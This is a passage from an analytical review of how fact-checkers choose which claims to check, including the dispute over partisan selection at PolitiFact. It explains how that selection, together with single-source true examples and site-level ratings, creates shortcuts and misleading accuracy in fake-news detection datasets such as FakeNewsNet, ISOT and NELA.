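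In *Fact-checks focus on famous politicians, not partisans*, Greene, Pisharody and colleagues (2024) counted how often PolitiFact checked each member of Congress from 2018 to 2021, including those it never checked. A fifth of the members received 90 per cent of the checks, and most received none. Members averaged 0.38 checks a year, and the highest count was 27.

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont received more checks than all the members from 22 states combined. Members from Arkansas, Nebraska, South Dakota and Wyoming received none. Members from Vermont, Wisconsin and West Virginia, which have 2.5 per cent of the American population, received 23 per cent of the checks. PolitiFact has partner newsrooms in Vermont and Wisconsin, which probably explains part of this.

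Greene and colleagues then used regression to estimate the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. The factors included each member's news coverage, social media following, time in office, and links to unreliable news sites. Party leaders received about two more checks a year than otherwise similar members, and members with more news coverage were also checked more. Being a Republican made almost no difference, adding an estimated 0.03 checks a year (95 per cent confidence interval −0.09 to 0.16).

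This is good evidence against a large partisan gap in the number of checks, but it does not rule out a moderate one. The interval runs from about 25 per cent fewer checks for Republicans to 42 per cent more, relative to the average of 0.38. The study covers only Congress, so it leaves out presidents, governors and most television commentators. A count of checks also cannot show whether PolitiFact picked one party's worst statements and the other's best.

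Greene and colleagues warn that a tool built on PolitiFact's data may work badly on claims by less prominent legislators. For example, a junior representative talking about a local dam may use words and make claims that rarely appear in training data drawn from Sanders and Trump.

### Who is mentioned and who is speaking

Chuai and colleagues reported a partisan difference in the names mentioned in 35,014 checked statements. The odds of mentioning Democrats were 88.1 per cent higher for false statements than for true ones, and the odds of mentioning Republicans were 26.5 per cent lower. The difference looks smaller when expressed as probabilities. Mentions of Democrats predominated in 12.7 per cent of all the statements, so the reported odds correspond to roughly 14 per cent of false statements and 8 per cent of true ones.

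The Republican result is less secure. In the statistical model, the gap between true and false statements can change with the time to the next election, so the 26.5 per cent figure applies at the election itself. At the average distance in the data, 11.6 months, the published coefficients imply odds only about 9 per cent lower. Chuai and colleagues also found no significant difference in mentions of Republicans when they compared true and false statements topic by topic.

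The person a statement mentions is often not the person who made it, so these results are not evidence that fact-checkers catch Democrats more often. In 2012 the Republican governor Rick Perry said that President Obama was a socialist, and PolitiFact rated this Pants on Fire. Chuai and colleagues count it as a false statement that mentions a Democrat. They could identify a Democratic or Republican politician as the speaker of 13,693 PolitiFact statements, of which Republicans made 8,053, or 59 per cent.

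Attacks on opponents probably explain much of the pattern. Chuai and colleagues counted words associated with anger, disgust and contempt, and found that false statements from both parties tended to combine such words with the names of opponents. The measure is crude because an angry word may not refer to the politician named in the same sentence. The link between falsehood and mentions of Democrats remained after Chuai and colleagues controlled for the speaker's party, so the larger number of Republican speakers does not fully explain it.

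The distinction matters for training because many classifiers receive a statement without the speaker's name. Such a classifier could learn to associate the word "Obama" with falsehood, although the false statements came largely from Obama's opponents. It might then rate an accurate sentence about Obama as more likely to be false than the same sentence about a Republican.

### The dispute over partisan selection

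Smart Politics (2011), a University of Minnesota blog, compiled PolitiFact's ratings and found that PolitiFact rated Republican statements false at three times the rate of Democratic ones. It quoted Adair's explanation that PolitiFact's journalists will check a statement if they think an elected official or talk show host is wrong. The blog asked why this method led to false ratings so much more often for Republicans than for Democrats.

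More recent complaints use similar counts. NewsBusters' *PolitiFact Hammers Trump and GOP as Liars, Goes Soft on Democrats* reports that PolitiFact put 110 of 130 checks of Republican officials on the false side of its scale, compared with 13 of 45 checks of Democrats, in a period including the first five months of 2025. Graham (2025) objects in *When ‘Fact-Checkers’ Are Weaponized Partisan Public Relations* that PolitiFact had published 1,124 checks of Trump while describing its choices as nonpartisan.

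The counts cannot prove bias, because one party may have made more false statements. The critics' better argument is about how journalists choose claims. Someone who asks whether a statement "sounds wrong" has to rely on what they already believe. If most people in a newsroom have similar politics, they may notice exaggerations by one party and overlook equally bad ones by the other. They could then get every verdict right and still publish a misleading picture of the two parties. Agreement between fact-checkers would not rule out this bias if they all overlooked the same claims. Since PolitiFact tries to choose from both parties "without keeping count", outsiders have no list of rejected claims to examine.

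Holan (2018), then PolitiFact's editor, replied to such criticism in *PolitiFact is not biased*, arguing that its journalists look for inaccurate statements regardless of who makes them, so a person or party that makes a series of them will be checked more. On this view, a quota would be misleading. If one party made twice as many serious false claims as the other, an equal number of critical articles about each would hide the difference. FactCheck.org partly addresses the criticism by trying to spend equal time reviewing each party's statements in the same venues, but it does not promise an equal number of articles.

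The verdicts give the defenders some support. If journalists were simply too suspicious of Republicans, they would often check Republican statements that turned out to be accurate. Republicans should then have a higher share of true verdicts than Democrats, but in PolitiFact's data they have a lower one. The critics can reply that the ratings themselves may be harsher on Republicans, which Greene and colleagues did not test, or that journalists may seek out Democratic statements they expect to confirm.

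PolitiFact's policy of checking the party in power more often doesn't fully explain the imbalance. It could explain the extra checks of Republicans in 2025, when they held the presidency and both houses of Congress. But PolitiFact also checked Republicans more than Democrats during Obama's first term.

### A model of the fact-checker's motives

Andreottola and Louis-Sidois (2025), in *Why Us and not Them?*, tried to infer PolitiFact's motives from its output between January 2009 and January 2013. They used an OpenAI model to identify the speakers' parties and found that PolitiFact had checked about 2,200 statements by Republicans and 1,200 by Democrats. They counted Half True verdicts as false, which put the share of false statements at 69 per cent for Republicans and 56 per cent for Democrats.

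They then built a game-theoretic model, which predicts what people will do when each responds to what the others are likely to do:

1. Two politicians, L and R, disagree about an issue. Either both have a true fact in their favour or only one of them does. The probability that only L has one is *p*ₗ, and the probability that only R has one is *p*ᵣ.
2. A politician without a true fact can admit this or invent one. L invents one with probability *f*ₗ and R with probability *f*ᵣ.
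3. If both report a fact, the fact-checker investigates one of them and tells voters whether it is true.
4. The voters choose between the politicians. One who has been caught inventing a fact loses and also suffers a "shame cost", such as damage to their reputation.

R reports a false fact when only L has a true one and R invents a rival, which happens with probability *p*ₗ*f*ᵣ. For L, the probability is *p*ᵣ*f*ₗ. A neutral fact-checker who wants to expose as many falsehoods as possible will check whichever politician is more likely to be lying. But if the fact-checker always checked R, R would stop inventing facts, and the fact-checker would do better to check L. The situation is stable only when

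*p*ₗ*f*ᵣ = *p*ᵣ*f*ₗ.

A neutral fact-checker should therefore find the same share of false statements on both sides, even if one side has fewer facts to use. PolitiFact's shares of 69 and 56 per cent do not fit this prediction.

Two kinds of bias do fit. In the first, the fact-checker values exposing a falsehood by L at *v*, which is slightly more than 1, instead of at 1. The condition becomes *p*ₗ*f*ᵣ = *v p*ᵣ*f*ₗ, so R's share of false statements is *v* times L's. If L stands for the Democrats, PolitiFact's figures imply that *v* is 69/56, or about 1.23. A fact-checker who was a little keener to catch Democrats could make Republicans look worse, because Democrats would become more careful. In the model, Republicans also receive more checks only if they lack true facts more often and the shame cost is low.

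The second possibility is a fact-checker with a strong bias towards Democrats, who wants to expose Republican falsehoods and confirm Democratic truths. This fact-checker would also produce PolitiFact's pattern if the shame cost is low and the reward for confirming truths is large enough. Andreottola and Louis-Sidois conclude that the pattern is inconsistent with an impartial fact-checker, though either of these opposite biases could produce it.

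That conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions. In the main model, at least one politician always has a true fact, so the two politicians' shares of false statements cannot add up to more than 100 per cent. PolitiFact's add up to 125. The model can therefore reproduce the direction of the difference but not the percentages. An appendix allows both politicians to lack facts, but it covers only a neutral fact-checker.

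The model also gives each politician just one fact to check on an issue. Real fact-checkers choose among many statements, some much more suspicious than others. Suppose a neutral fact-checker investigates every statement that is at least 50 per cent likely to be false. Republicans make three such statements, with probabilities of 90, 70 and 50 per cent, and Democrats make two, with probabilities of 60 and 50 per cent. The fact-checker will check more Republican statements and, on average, find 70 per cent of them false, against 55 per cent for Democrats, despite applying the same rule to both parties. These figures are close to PolitiFact's.

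Finally, Andreottola and Louis-Sidois assume that fact-checkers do not publish results selectively, because this would violate their professional guidelines. FactCheck.org openly drops claims that prove accurate, so the model would need changing to apply there. The paper gives a good reason not to treat a higher share of false verdicts for Republicans as proof of a bias towards Democrats, but it is much less convincing as evidence that PolitiFact was biased at all.

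### Different populations, different answers

The studies seem to conflict partly because they count different things.

| Source | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Greene and colleagues | PolitiFact's checks of each member of Congress, 2018–2021 | No clear party difference in the number of checks |
| Andreottola and Louis-Sidois | PolitiFact's checks of speakers with a party affiliation, 2009–2013 | More checks of Republicans, and a higher share false |
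| Chuai and colleagues | Names mentioned in PolitiFact and Snopes statements, 2008–2023 | False statements mention Democrats more often than true ones do |
| NewsBusters | PolitiFact's checks of officials in a period including early 2025 | 85 per cent false for Republicans, 29 per cent for Democrats |

All four results can be correct. PolitiFact could check the average Republican and Democratic member of Congress equally often and still check more Republicans overall, for example because it also checks presidential candidates. In 2012 the Republicans had a contested presidential primary, while Obama had no serious challenger for his party's nomination, so there were more Republican campaign statements to check. Many of those statements would have been about Obama, which would also have increased the number of false statements mentioning a Democrat.

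None of the studies measured how accurate the unchecked statements were, so the same archive can fit opposite explanations. The table shows two hypothetical situations that would both produce roughly the same numbers of true and false verdicts as Andreottola and Louis-Sidois found.

| Statements | If the parties were equally accurate | If PolitiFact treated the parties equally |
|---|---|---|
| False, by Republicans | 4,000 made, 38% checked | 7,600 made, 20% checked |
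| True, by Republicans | 16,000 made, 4% checked | 17,000 made, 4% checked |
| False, by Democrats | 4,000 made, 17% checked | 3,350 made, 20% checked |
| True, by Democrats | 16,000 made, 3% checked | 13,250 made, 4% checked |

In the first situation, 20 per cent of each party's statements are false, but PolitiFact is more than twice as likely to check a false statement from a Republican as one from a Democrat. In the second, 31 per cent of Republican statements and 20 per cent of Democratic ones are false, and PolitiFact treats the parties alike. A classifier trained on the archive would learn the same associations either way, but its error rates on unchecked statements could be very different.

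To find out which explanation is closer to the truth, researchers would have to draw a random sample of factual statements from each party and check all of them, including the dull ones. About 300 from each party would usually be enough to distinguish 31 per cent from 20 per cent. At Glenn Kessler's rate, one journalist would need three years to check all 600. The researchers would also need to estimate how many statements each party made in total, to calculate the share that PolitiFact checked.

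Greene and colleagues suggest a smaller version in which fact-checkers add a random sample of members of Congress, balanced by state and seniority, to their normal work. They also want fact-checkers to record which statements they evaluated and how they decided whether each was checkable. Such a log would take little effort to keep and would show whether journalists rejected one party's claims more readily, but it would omit claims that nobody in the newsroom had noticed.

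### Topics, places and platforms

The share of true verdicts varies widely by topic. The table uses Chuai and colleagues' counts from PolitiFact and Snopes, with half-truths counted as false.

| Topic tag | True | False | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 699 | 1,130 | 38% |
| Education | 461 | 845 | 35% |
| Immigration | 287 | 935 | 23% |
| Fauxtography (doubtful photographs and videos) | 330 | 1,669 | 17% |
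| Coronavirus | 156 | 1,334 | 10% |
| Junk news | 3 | 1,412 | 0.2% |

Chuai and colleagues conclude that the mix of topics does not depend on whether statements are true or false. They base this partly on a test of whether the average topic share is the same among true and false statements. But the shares in each group add up to roughly the same total, so the averages will be nearly equal even if individual topics differ widely, as the table shows they do. A classifier could do better than chance on these data by learning that claims about the coronavirus are usually false and claims about the economy are true somewhat more often.

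Large areas of politics receive very little fact-checking. Duke Reporters' Lab's *Vast gaps in fact-checking across the U.S. allow politicians to elude scrutiny* reviewed the 2022 elections and found that established national organisations covered some prominent state and local races but could not keep up with the size of the American political system. Language gaps are larger still, since active fact-checking projects publish in only 70 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. The fact-checkers in *What makes a claim checkworthy?* also preferred claims connected to their own region. An international rumour may therefore have a verdict in German but not in most of the other languages in which it spreads.

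Platform partnerships also changed the selection of claims. FactCheck.org worked with Meta from December 2016 to April 2025. Its staff chose and wrote the articles, and *Our Process* states that Meta had no control over their content. But the staff sent Meta links to articles that debunked misinformation, and Meta used these to reduce the spread of false posts. Meta could not have used a fact-check that confirmed a post for this purpose.

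Such work can change the mix of verdicts in an archive like PolitiFact's. Chuai and colleagues list 4,335 statements tagged "Facebook fact-checks", of which 4,009 (92 per cent) were false. If they all came from PolitiFact, they made up 19 per cent of its statements, and without them its share of true verdicts would rise from 27.5 to 32 per cent. Researchers comparing verdicts from before and after the partnership should therefore analyse the tagged posts separately. Otherwise, they could mistake a change in PolitiFact's sources for a change in how often people tell the truth.

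## Finding true examples, and the shortcuts they create

A two-class classifier needs both true and fake examples, but fact-checkers supply few true ones. FactCheck.org drops claims that prove accurate, and favourable verdicts make up only 7.5 per cent of LIAR-New. GossipCop, which provided most of the fakes in FakeNewsNet, scored almost 90 per cent of its stories below 5 out of 10. Shu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the site's purpose of exposing false stories.

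Researchers therefore often take their true examples from somewhere else, such as a respected news agency. This takes little work and usually leads to high test scores. But if all the true texts come from one source and all the fakes from another, a classifier can score well just by recognising the source.

### The options

| Source of true examples | In its favour | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
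| Claims that fact-checkers rated true | Both classes went through the same selection and checking | There are few, and many had sounded doubtful |
| Articles from a trusted outlet | Thousands of texts at almost no cost | They share one outlet's style and subjects |
| All articles from sites with a good rating | Very large collections from many outlets | Good sites make mistakes, and bad sites publish accurate news |
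| The fact-checker's correction of each false claim | Each true text has the same subject as a fake one | It reads like a correction |

Taking true examples only from claims that fact-checkers rated true keeps the two classes most alike, because the same journalists chose and worded the claims in both. *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* gives some evidence for this. For each dataset, the researchers trained a simple classifier on only the 40 most frequent words. These words did not predict the label suspiciously well in LIAR and LIAR-New, which take both classes from PolitiFact, but they did in 12 other datasets, including TruthSeeker2023, where nearly all tweets that mention politicians are labeled false.

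PolitiFact looks for statements that sound wrong, so the ones it rates true are often surprising. A classifier trained on them gets few examples of ordinary news, which is most of what it would have to classify on a social network.

The classes will also be very unequal, as they were in MuMiN. Its team left the dataset at about 95 per cent misinformation and reported a separate F1 for each class. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues explain that adding articles from trusted outlets might have let a classifier separate the added texts from the original ones, making the task "superficially easier yet futile". Discarding fakes until the classes were equal would have removed almost nine-tenths of the largest version.

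Classifiers can use a tweet's posting time as a shortcut. *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* found that in two widely used Twitter datasets, Twitter15 and Twitter16, the first three digits of a tweet's ID, which reflect when it was posted, predicted its label far better than chance.

### Where FakeNewsNet's true stories came from

Shu and colleagues needed true celebrity stories to compare with GossipCop's false ones. They downloaded them from E! Online, an entertainment news site, and counted every article there as true. All the true stories therefore came from one publisher, while the fake ones came from about 200. They could have used the GossipCop stories that scored 5 or more, but there were only about 600.

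The two sources differ in ways that have nothing to do with truth. One of them shows up in the dataset's own statistics:

| Part of FakeNewsNet | Fake articles with images | True articles with images |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrity news | 1,650 of 5,323 (31%) | 16,767 of 16,817 (99.7%) |
| Political news | 336 of 432 (78%) | 447 of 624 (72%) |

A program that ignored the text and labelled articles true if they came with an image and fake if they did not would correctly classify about 92 per cent of the celebrity articles. It would correctly classify 51 per cent of the political articles, where both the true and the fake articles came from PolitiFact. The images may be missing only because the researchers had to recover many of the fake stories from archives.

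A program that reads only text can find similar clues. Zhou and colleagues trained a logistic regression model on FakeNewsNet's headlines. This kind of model gives each word a weight and adds the weights up, ignoring word order. The words that pointed most strongly to the unreliable class were "trump", "brad", "pitt", "jenner" and a misspelling of "jennifer". Those for the reliable class were "season", "at", "2018", "the" and "awards".

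The model was about 78 per cent accurate. BERT, which can use word order and context and was also given the articles, reached 81 per cent. Zhou and colleagues conclude that most of the available signal is in the choice of words, and they attribute this to how fact-checkers select stories. GossipCop investigated sensational headlines about very famous people, so their names became a sign of fake news, and a classifier would be more likely to mislabel an accurate report about Brad Pitt. E! Online probably contributed too, since "season" and "awards" suggest routine coverage of television and prize ceremonies.

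Both scores may also be less impressive than they look. About 75 per cent of FakeNewsNet's articles are true, so if Zhou and colleagues kept that balance, labelling every article true would have scored almost as well.

A less obvious problem with the political part is that a classifier could separate its fake and true articles by genre. Shu and colleagues took the fake articles from PolitiFact's "fake news" subject page and the true ones from its list of statements rated True. The fake class is therefore likely to contain many invented news stories, while the true class probably includes transcripts and other pages where politicians made accurate statements.

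### Why training favours the source

If every true article in a dataset comes from Reuters and every fake one from a disreputable website, a classifier could learn to call an article true because its facts are right or because it reads like Reuters. When the labels are correct, both rules give the same answers on every training example, so training penalizes them equally, but house style is much easier to detect than factual accuracy.

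An accurate article from a disreputable website could be used to distinguish between the rules. But if the researcher has labelled everything from that website fake, the article carries the wrong label, and training will favour the rule about style.

The ISOT corpus, another popular dataset, was built this way. Its 21,417 true articles all come from Reuters, and its 23,481 fake ones come from outlets that fact-checking organisations had flagged. Classifiers regularly score above 98 per cent on it. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, looked for the reasons and found three obvious ones:

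- The dataset gives each article a subject tag, and no tag appears in both classes. A program that saw only the tag reached a perfect F1 of 1.
- The label "(Reuters)" appears in 99.2 per cent of the true articles and 0.04 per cent of the fake ones.
- There are so many duplicates that, in an ordinary random split, 19 per cent of the test articles also appear in the training set.

Removing the tags, the agency's name and the duplicates lowered the F1 of a word-count model using the article text only from 0.994 to 0.981. Verma then deleted the 1,000 words with the largest weights, and the model still reached 0.926. Before this deletion, the words that most suggested a true article included "said" and the days of the week, which news agencies use constantly. Those that most suggested a fake one included "video", "featured" and "getty", which come from image credits and web page layouts. True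 and fake articles differ in style throughout the text, so deleting a few giveaway words doesn't remove the difference.

Verma also took models trained on ISOT and tested them on LIAR's political statements. Given a randomly chosen fake statement and a randomly chosen true one, the models gave the fake one a higher fakeness score only 54% to 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. All of them were less accurate than a program that called every statement true.

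This test was harsh. LIAR's statements average 18 words and ISOT's articles 415, so the models faced a different kind of text as well as different sources. Even models trained on LIAR get only about 65 per cent right. Still, the result makes it unlikely that a model scoring 99 per cent on ISOT has learned to recognise falsehood in general.

### Recognising websites

Using many outlets for each class should make it harder for a classifier to learn a single house style. The NELA series of datasets does this, with hundreds of thousands of articles taken directly from news sites and labelled using site ratings from organisations such as Media Bias/Fact Check. This avoids the bias from fact-checkers choosing unusual stories, but the labels describe whole websites rather than individual claims.

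Zhou and colleagues used the 2018 version to find out whether classifiers were simply memorising which site had which label. They ran three tests:

1. They split the articles at random, as most researchers do, so that the same sites appeared in training and testing.
2. They split the sites instead, so that every test article came from a site the model had not seen.
3. They went back to the random split but shuffled the labels among the sites. A site's label now had nothing to do with its reliability, and a model could succeed only by recognising sites.

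The two classes were equal in size, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Model and input | Random split | Unseen sites | Random split, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts, headline only | 77.45% | 67.18% | 66.29% |
| RoBERTa, headline only | 85.22% | 70.40% | 74.37% |
| RoBERTa, headline and article | 96.94% | 80.36% | 95.04% |

RoBERTa's accuracy fell by more than 16 points on unseen sites, but by less than two with shuffled labels. The shuffled test proves only that RoBERTa can memorise sites, not that it did so when the labels were real. Together with the fall on unseen sites, though, it is strong evidence that memorisation produced much of the 97 per cent accuracy.

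The figure for unseen sites matters most in practice. A social media company can block known unreliable sites with a list, so it needs a classifier mainly for new ones. The 80.36 per cent is an average over five ways of dividing the sites, with a standard deviation of almost 12 points. One division gave more than 90 per cent and another less than 60.

Zhou and colleagues suspected the result depended on how closely the new sites resembled the old ones. For each test site, they measured the distance in RoBERTa's internal representation to the nearest training site with the opposite label and to the nearest one with the same label, then divided the first by the second. A high ratio means the site is much closer to a training site of its own class than to any of the other class. On one measure of distance, the ratio averaged 11.6 for the ten sites with the highest accuracy and 5.8 for the ten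 with the lowest. Three other measures gave the same pattern. The model may therefore do worst on a new kind of unreliable site. It also tended to make mistakes on political stories and do better on sport, where there is less reason to publish disinformation.

Time made less difference. When Zhou and colleagues tested the models on articles from 2019, accuracy did not clearly decline over the year. Verma found something similar on ISOT. Sites probably keep much the same style from year to year, so a classifier can still recognise them.

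### Does a site's rating fit its articles?

On 6 September 2018 the Daily Mail reported that Roy Moore, a defeated US Senate candidate, was suing the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen for 95 million dollars. The story was accurate and much like reports that day from the BBC and other highly rated outlets. But Zhou and colleagues found that the story was labelled unreliable because Media Bias/Fact Check rated the Daily Mail low for factual reporting.

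Some scholars define fake news by the publisher's intentions and working methods. Under that definition, a site's rating is the right label for everything it publishes. Such labels become a problem when a researcher uses them to train a program meant to identify false articles.

Park, Mergerson and colleagues (2023), in *Misinformation Detection Algorithms and Fairness across Political Ideologies*, measured how often ratings of news sites agree with checks of individual articles. They selected 1,000 political articles from NELA from ten days in February 2018, with equal numbers from left- and right-leaning sites and from sites with good and bad ratings. The ratings came from NewsGuard, which employs journalists to assess news sites. Two doctoral students in journalism, one of them a former fact-checker, then checked the claims in each article. They left out articles that were politically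 neutral, off topic or impossible to verify, leaving 706. They judged 516 of these mostly true, 169 a mixture of true and false, and 21 mostly false, and counted the last two groups as fake.

The comparison below covers 662 articles. It omits 44 from CNN and NPR, which Park and colleagues had classed as politically neutral sites.

| | Article judged fake | Article judged true | Share fake |
|---|---|---|---|
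| Site rated unreliable | 118 | 250 | 32% |
| Site rated reliable | 72 | 222 | 24% |

The site's rating matched the judgment of the article in 340 cases, or 51 per cent. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.07. More than two-thirds of the articles from sites rated unreliable were accurate, and articles from these sites were only slightly more likely to be fake than those from reliable sites. Bipartisan Report, a left-leaning site with a bad rating, had 12 fake articles out of 76, while NewsBusters, a conservative site with a good rating, had 32 out of 79. Ratings of political leaning matched the students' judgment of the article 95 per cent of the time.

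The agreement would probably be higher in a broader sample. The CNN and NPR articles were all accurate, and adding them back raises it to 54 per cent. Dropping neutral articles may also have removed a good deal of careful reporting. The fake class consists largely of articles that mixed true and false claims, and a stricter definition would have given different results. Even so, people would want to use a classifier on partisan sites like these, where the site's rating was a very poor guide to the accuracy of a particular article.

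Park and colleagues also trained a classifier on the article-level labels, and it was 74.5 per cent accurate. The same method had reached 87.85 per cent in earlier work with site-level labels. The article-level training set was much smaller, which may explain part of the gap. An accuracy of 74.5 per cent is still poor, because calling every article true would have scored at least 71 per cent on these data. The paper gives this baseline as 58.9 per cent, apparently because one of its tables swaps the true and fake counts for right-leaning articles.

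Torabi Asr and Taboada had already seen this problem in 2018. They trained a classifier on about 20,000 articles from eight sources. An earlier study had labelled each article satire, hoax, propaganda or trusted according to its publisher. The classifier's F1 was 0.96 on the data they used to tune it but 0.75 on test articles from other websites. When they ran it on the election stories that BuzzFeed's journalists had checked one by one, it most often output "hoax" for stories with each of BuzzFeed's four ratings, including "mostly true". It did better on stories from Snopes, which covered many subjects, so it may have been relying partly on topics that disreputable sites favour.

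### Whose list of sites?

Researchers who use site-level labels also have to decide whose ratings to trust. Bozarth, Saraf and Budak (2020), in *Higher Ground?*, compared five lists of fake-news sites that other studies had used, with 1,884 sites in total. About half the sites were on only one list, and 5.7 per cent were on all five.

The Jaccard similarity of each pair of lists, which is the number of sites on both lists divided by the number on at least one, ranged from 0.08 to 0.48. The lowest figure is partly due to a difference in size, since the Daily Dot listed 175 sites and Media Bias/Fact Check listed 1,183. It implies that about 100 sites were on both, which is more than half of the shorter list. The highest figure compares PolitiFact's list of 327 sites with a list that researchers had compiled partly from PolitiFact's, so it doesn't show independent agreement.

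The choice of list greatly affected how common fake news appeared. Bozarth and colleagues counted links in tweets about Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton around the 2016 election. Depending on the list, the share of news links that went to fake-news sites ranged from about 2 to more than 40 per cent. Most of the difference came from sites that publish both accurate and inaccurate material. Without them, the range was 1.3 to 20.1 per cent. Mixed sites pose the same problem as PolitiFact's Half True rating, but a decision about one popular site can change thousands of labels.

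The choice between three lists of mainstream sites hardly affected the results. This is reassuring for studies that count links, but Bozarth and colleagues did not train a classifier. The source of true examples could still matter a great deal for training, because an agency like Reuters and a site like E! Online give a classifier very different styles to learn.

### Corrections as true examples

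A researcher can avoid using different publishers for true and false examples by taking both from the same fact-check. Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) did this in *BharatGather* for rumours about festivals, protests and other mass gatherings in India. They collected articles from five Indian fact-checkers. For two of the five fact-checkers, they used the language model Qwen3-32B to extract the claim and the verified fact from each article. Both became training texts, with the claim labelled false and the fact labelled true.

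Suppose a fact-check is about a video of a crowd. The false example might be "Video shows a stampede at the Kumbh Mela", and the true one "The video is from a football match in 2019 and has no connection with the Kumbh Mela". Both mention the festival, so a classifier can no longer infer the label from its name. Every debunking also provides a true example, which largely solves the shortage.

The two sentences still differ in a way that a classifier can learn, because the true one is a correction. Corrections often contain denials, dates and phrases such as "has no connection with", and ordinary accurate news seldom reads like this. Someone spreading a rumour could also write "The video is not from a football match", and a classifier that had learned to label corrections as true might label that sentence true as well.

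Bramhecha and colleagues added 360 summaries of YouTube news reports, mostly from established channels, to the true class. They also had Qwen3-32B write 3,595 more texts, some faithful paraphrases and others subtly misleading. Because the same model wrote both kinds, they should differ less in general style. But the researchers told it to make dates vaguer and the language slightly more emotional in the misleading texts, which may have created new shortcuts in the fake class.

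BERT reached 96.1 per cent accuracy on the finished dataset of 14,646 texts. Bramhecha and colleagues acknowledge that the two classes differ widely in wording and meaning, and suggest bringing them closer in future versions. They removed duplicates before dividing the data, but this would not catch paraphrases, so a rewritten claim could be in the test set while its original was in the training set. The score is therefore weak evidence that the classifier could judge a new rumour at the next festival.

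### Newer models

More capable models have not solved the problem. Verma compared a word-count model with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on the cleaned ISOT articles. On a random split, DistilBERT scored slightly higher, with an F1 of 0.999 against 0.991. When the test articles had different subject tags from the training articles, and after adjusting for the changed share of fakes, DistilBERT's F1 fell to 0.69, while the word-count model's fell only to 0.94. DistilBERT had apparently learned the differences between the original sources more precisely, so its score fell further when those differences changed.

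Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, tested seven detectors on 16 datasets, including both parts of FakeNewsNet. In one experiment, they used a language model to rewrite the articles so that style was linked to the label in training and the link was reversed in the test. For example, the true articles might use simple words in training and complex ones in the test. A detector that ignored style would score about the same as before. When they manipulated word choice, BERT's average accuracy fell from 78 per cent to 7, and the accuracy of three methods designed to resist such biases fell to between 7 and 16 per cent. Scores this far below 50 per cent mean that the detectors were relying on style, which indicated the wrong label in the test.

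Patterns in real datasets don't usually reverse so completely, so these figures show what detectors can learn, not how often they fail in practice. Wan and colleagues also tested patterns that already existed in the data. On FakeNewsNet's celebrity stories, they reversed the link between the label and how predictable the text was to a language model. The accuracy of DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, fell from 79 to 26 per cent. Reversing the link between the label and topic lowered it by only three points. Some of these test sets were probably very small, so the exact figures are uncertain.

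When Wan and colleagues manipulated the style of the texts, the results hardly changed for Mistral and Llama 3, two language models that had received instructions but no training on the datasets. The models could not have learned a pattern from examples they had never seen, but they were only 54 and 59 per cent accurate on the original texts. Current models are far stronger, so they would probably be more accurate, and they would have the same protection against the quirks of a particular training set.

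Language models that were not trained on site-level labels may still judge a text by its source, because their other training data includes text about news outlets. *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) compared three language models' ratings of outlets with those of NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check, and found that the models associated credibility with particular linguistic features. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports that models which process both images and text have built-in expectations about the credibility of news sources, and that these affect their judgments. The study covered only eight outlets and was mainly in English. A model with such expectations could rate an accurate Daily Mail story as less credible because of where it was published.

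## How selection changes error rates in use

A classifier can perform well on fact-checked claims and still make far more mistakes on a social media feed, even if every label is right and it has learned no shortcut from its sources. Fact-checkers are more likely to examine a fake than a true item, so the same classifier score implies a different probability that an item is fake on the feed than among fact-checked claims. A simple formula corrects part of the error. The rest depends on the items fact-checkers didn't examine, so researchers can't estimate it from fact-checkers' archives.

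### The odds among checked items

The effect is easiest to follow in odds, meaning the number of fakes for each true item. If 10 per cent of items are fake, the odds are 1/9. Let *x* be the text, let *y* = 1 mean that it is fake and *y* = 0 that it is true, and let *S* = 1 mean that a fact-checker examined it. Hein (2008), in *Binary classification under sample selection bias*, starts from Bayes' theorem, which gives the probability that a checked item is fake:

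P(*y*=1 | *x*, *S*=1) = P(*S*=1 | *x*, *y*=1) × P(*y*=1 | *x*) / P(*S*=1 | *x*).

The same equation holds for true items, with *y* = 0 in place of *y* = 1. Dividing the first equation by the second removes P(*S*=1 | *x*) and leaves

odds of fake among checked items = odds of fake among all items × P(*S*=1 | *x*, *y*=1) / P(*S*=1 | *x*, *y*=0),

where both odds are for items with text *x*. The last fraction is the selection ratio. It is the number of times likelier fact-checkers are to examine a fake than a true item that looks the same to the classifier. Two such items can exist because the truth of a sentence may depend on its date or on facts that it doesn't mention.

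Suppose people publish 1,000 similar posts, of which 100 are fake. Fact-checkers examine 20 of the fakes (20 per cent) and 18 of the 900 true posts (2 per cent), so the selection ratio is 10. The odds that a post is fake are 100/900 among all posts and 20/18 among checked posts, so the share of fakes rises from 10 to 53 per cent. A classifier trained on the checked posts would learn the 53 per cent rate.

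FactCheck.org's practice of dropping accurate claims is the extreme case. If no true item is checked, the fraction's denominator is zero and every item in the archive is fake, regardless of its text. Hein notes that the checked items then give no information about the actual odds.

### If the ratio is 1

Suppose fact-checkers examined 25 per cent of health posts and 1 per cent of sport posts, without regard to whether they were true. The archive would overrepresent health posts, but the share of fakes within each subject would be right.

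In *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, Zadrozny (2004) considers this the most important case in practice and tests how several learning methods cope with it. In one experiment, people under 30 were nine times as likely as older people to enter the training data. With enough examples, logistic regression did almost as well on the biased data as on a random sample. Naive Bayes, which treats every feature as independent evidence, got worse as the biased sample grew. Logistic regression is this robust only if its equation can describe young and old people equally well. A simple model trained mostly on health posts could therefore misclassify posts about sport.

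The ratio is 1 only if the classifier's input includes everything that affects both selection and truth. Zadrozny advises including all the variables that affect selection, as a medical researcher would include whatever doctors considered when choosing a treatment. Researchers can do some of this with fact-checks. PolitiFact mostly checks famous politicians, so they could add the speaker's name and news coverage to the text. But journalists also check a figure because they happen to know it is wrong, or keep investigating because the speaker could not support it. No dataset records these reasons, which make a false statement more likely to enter the archive than a true one with the same wording.

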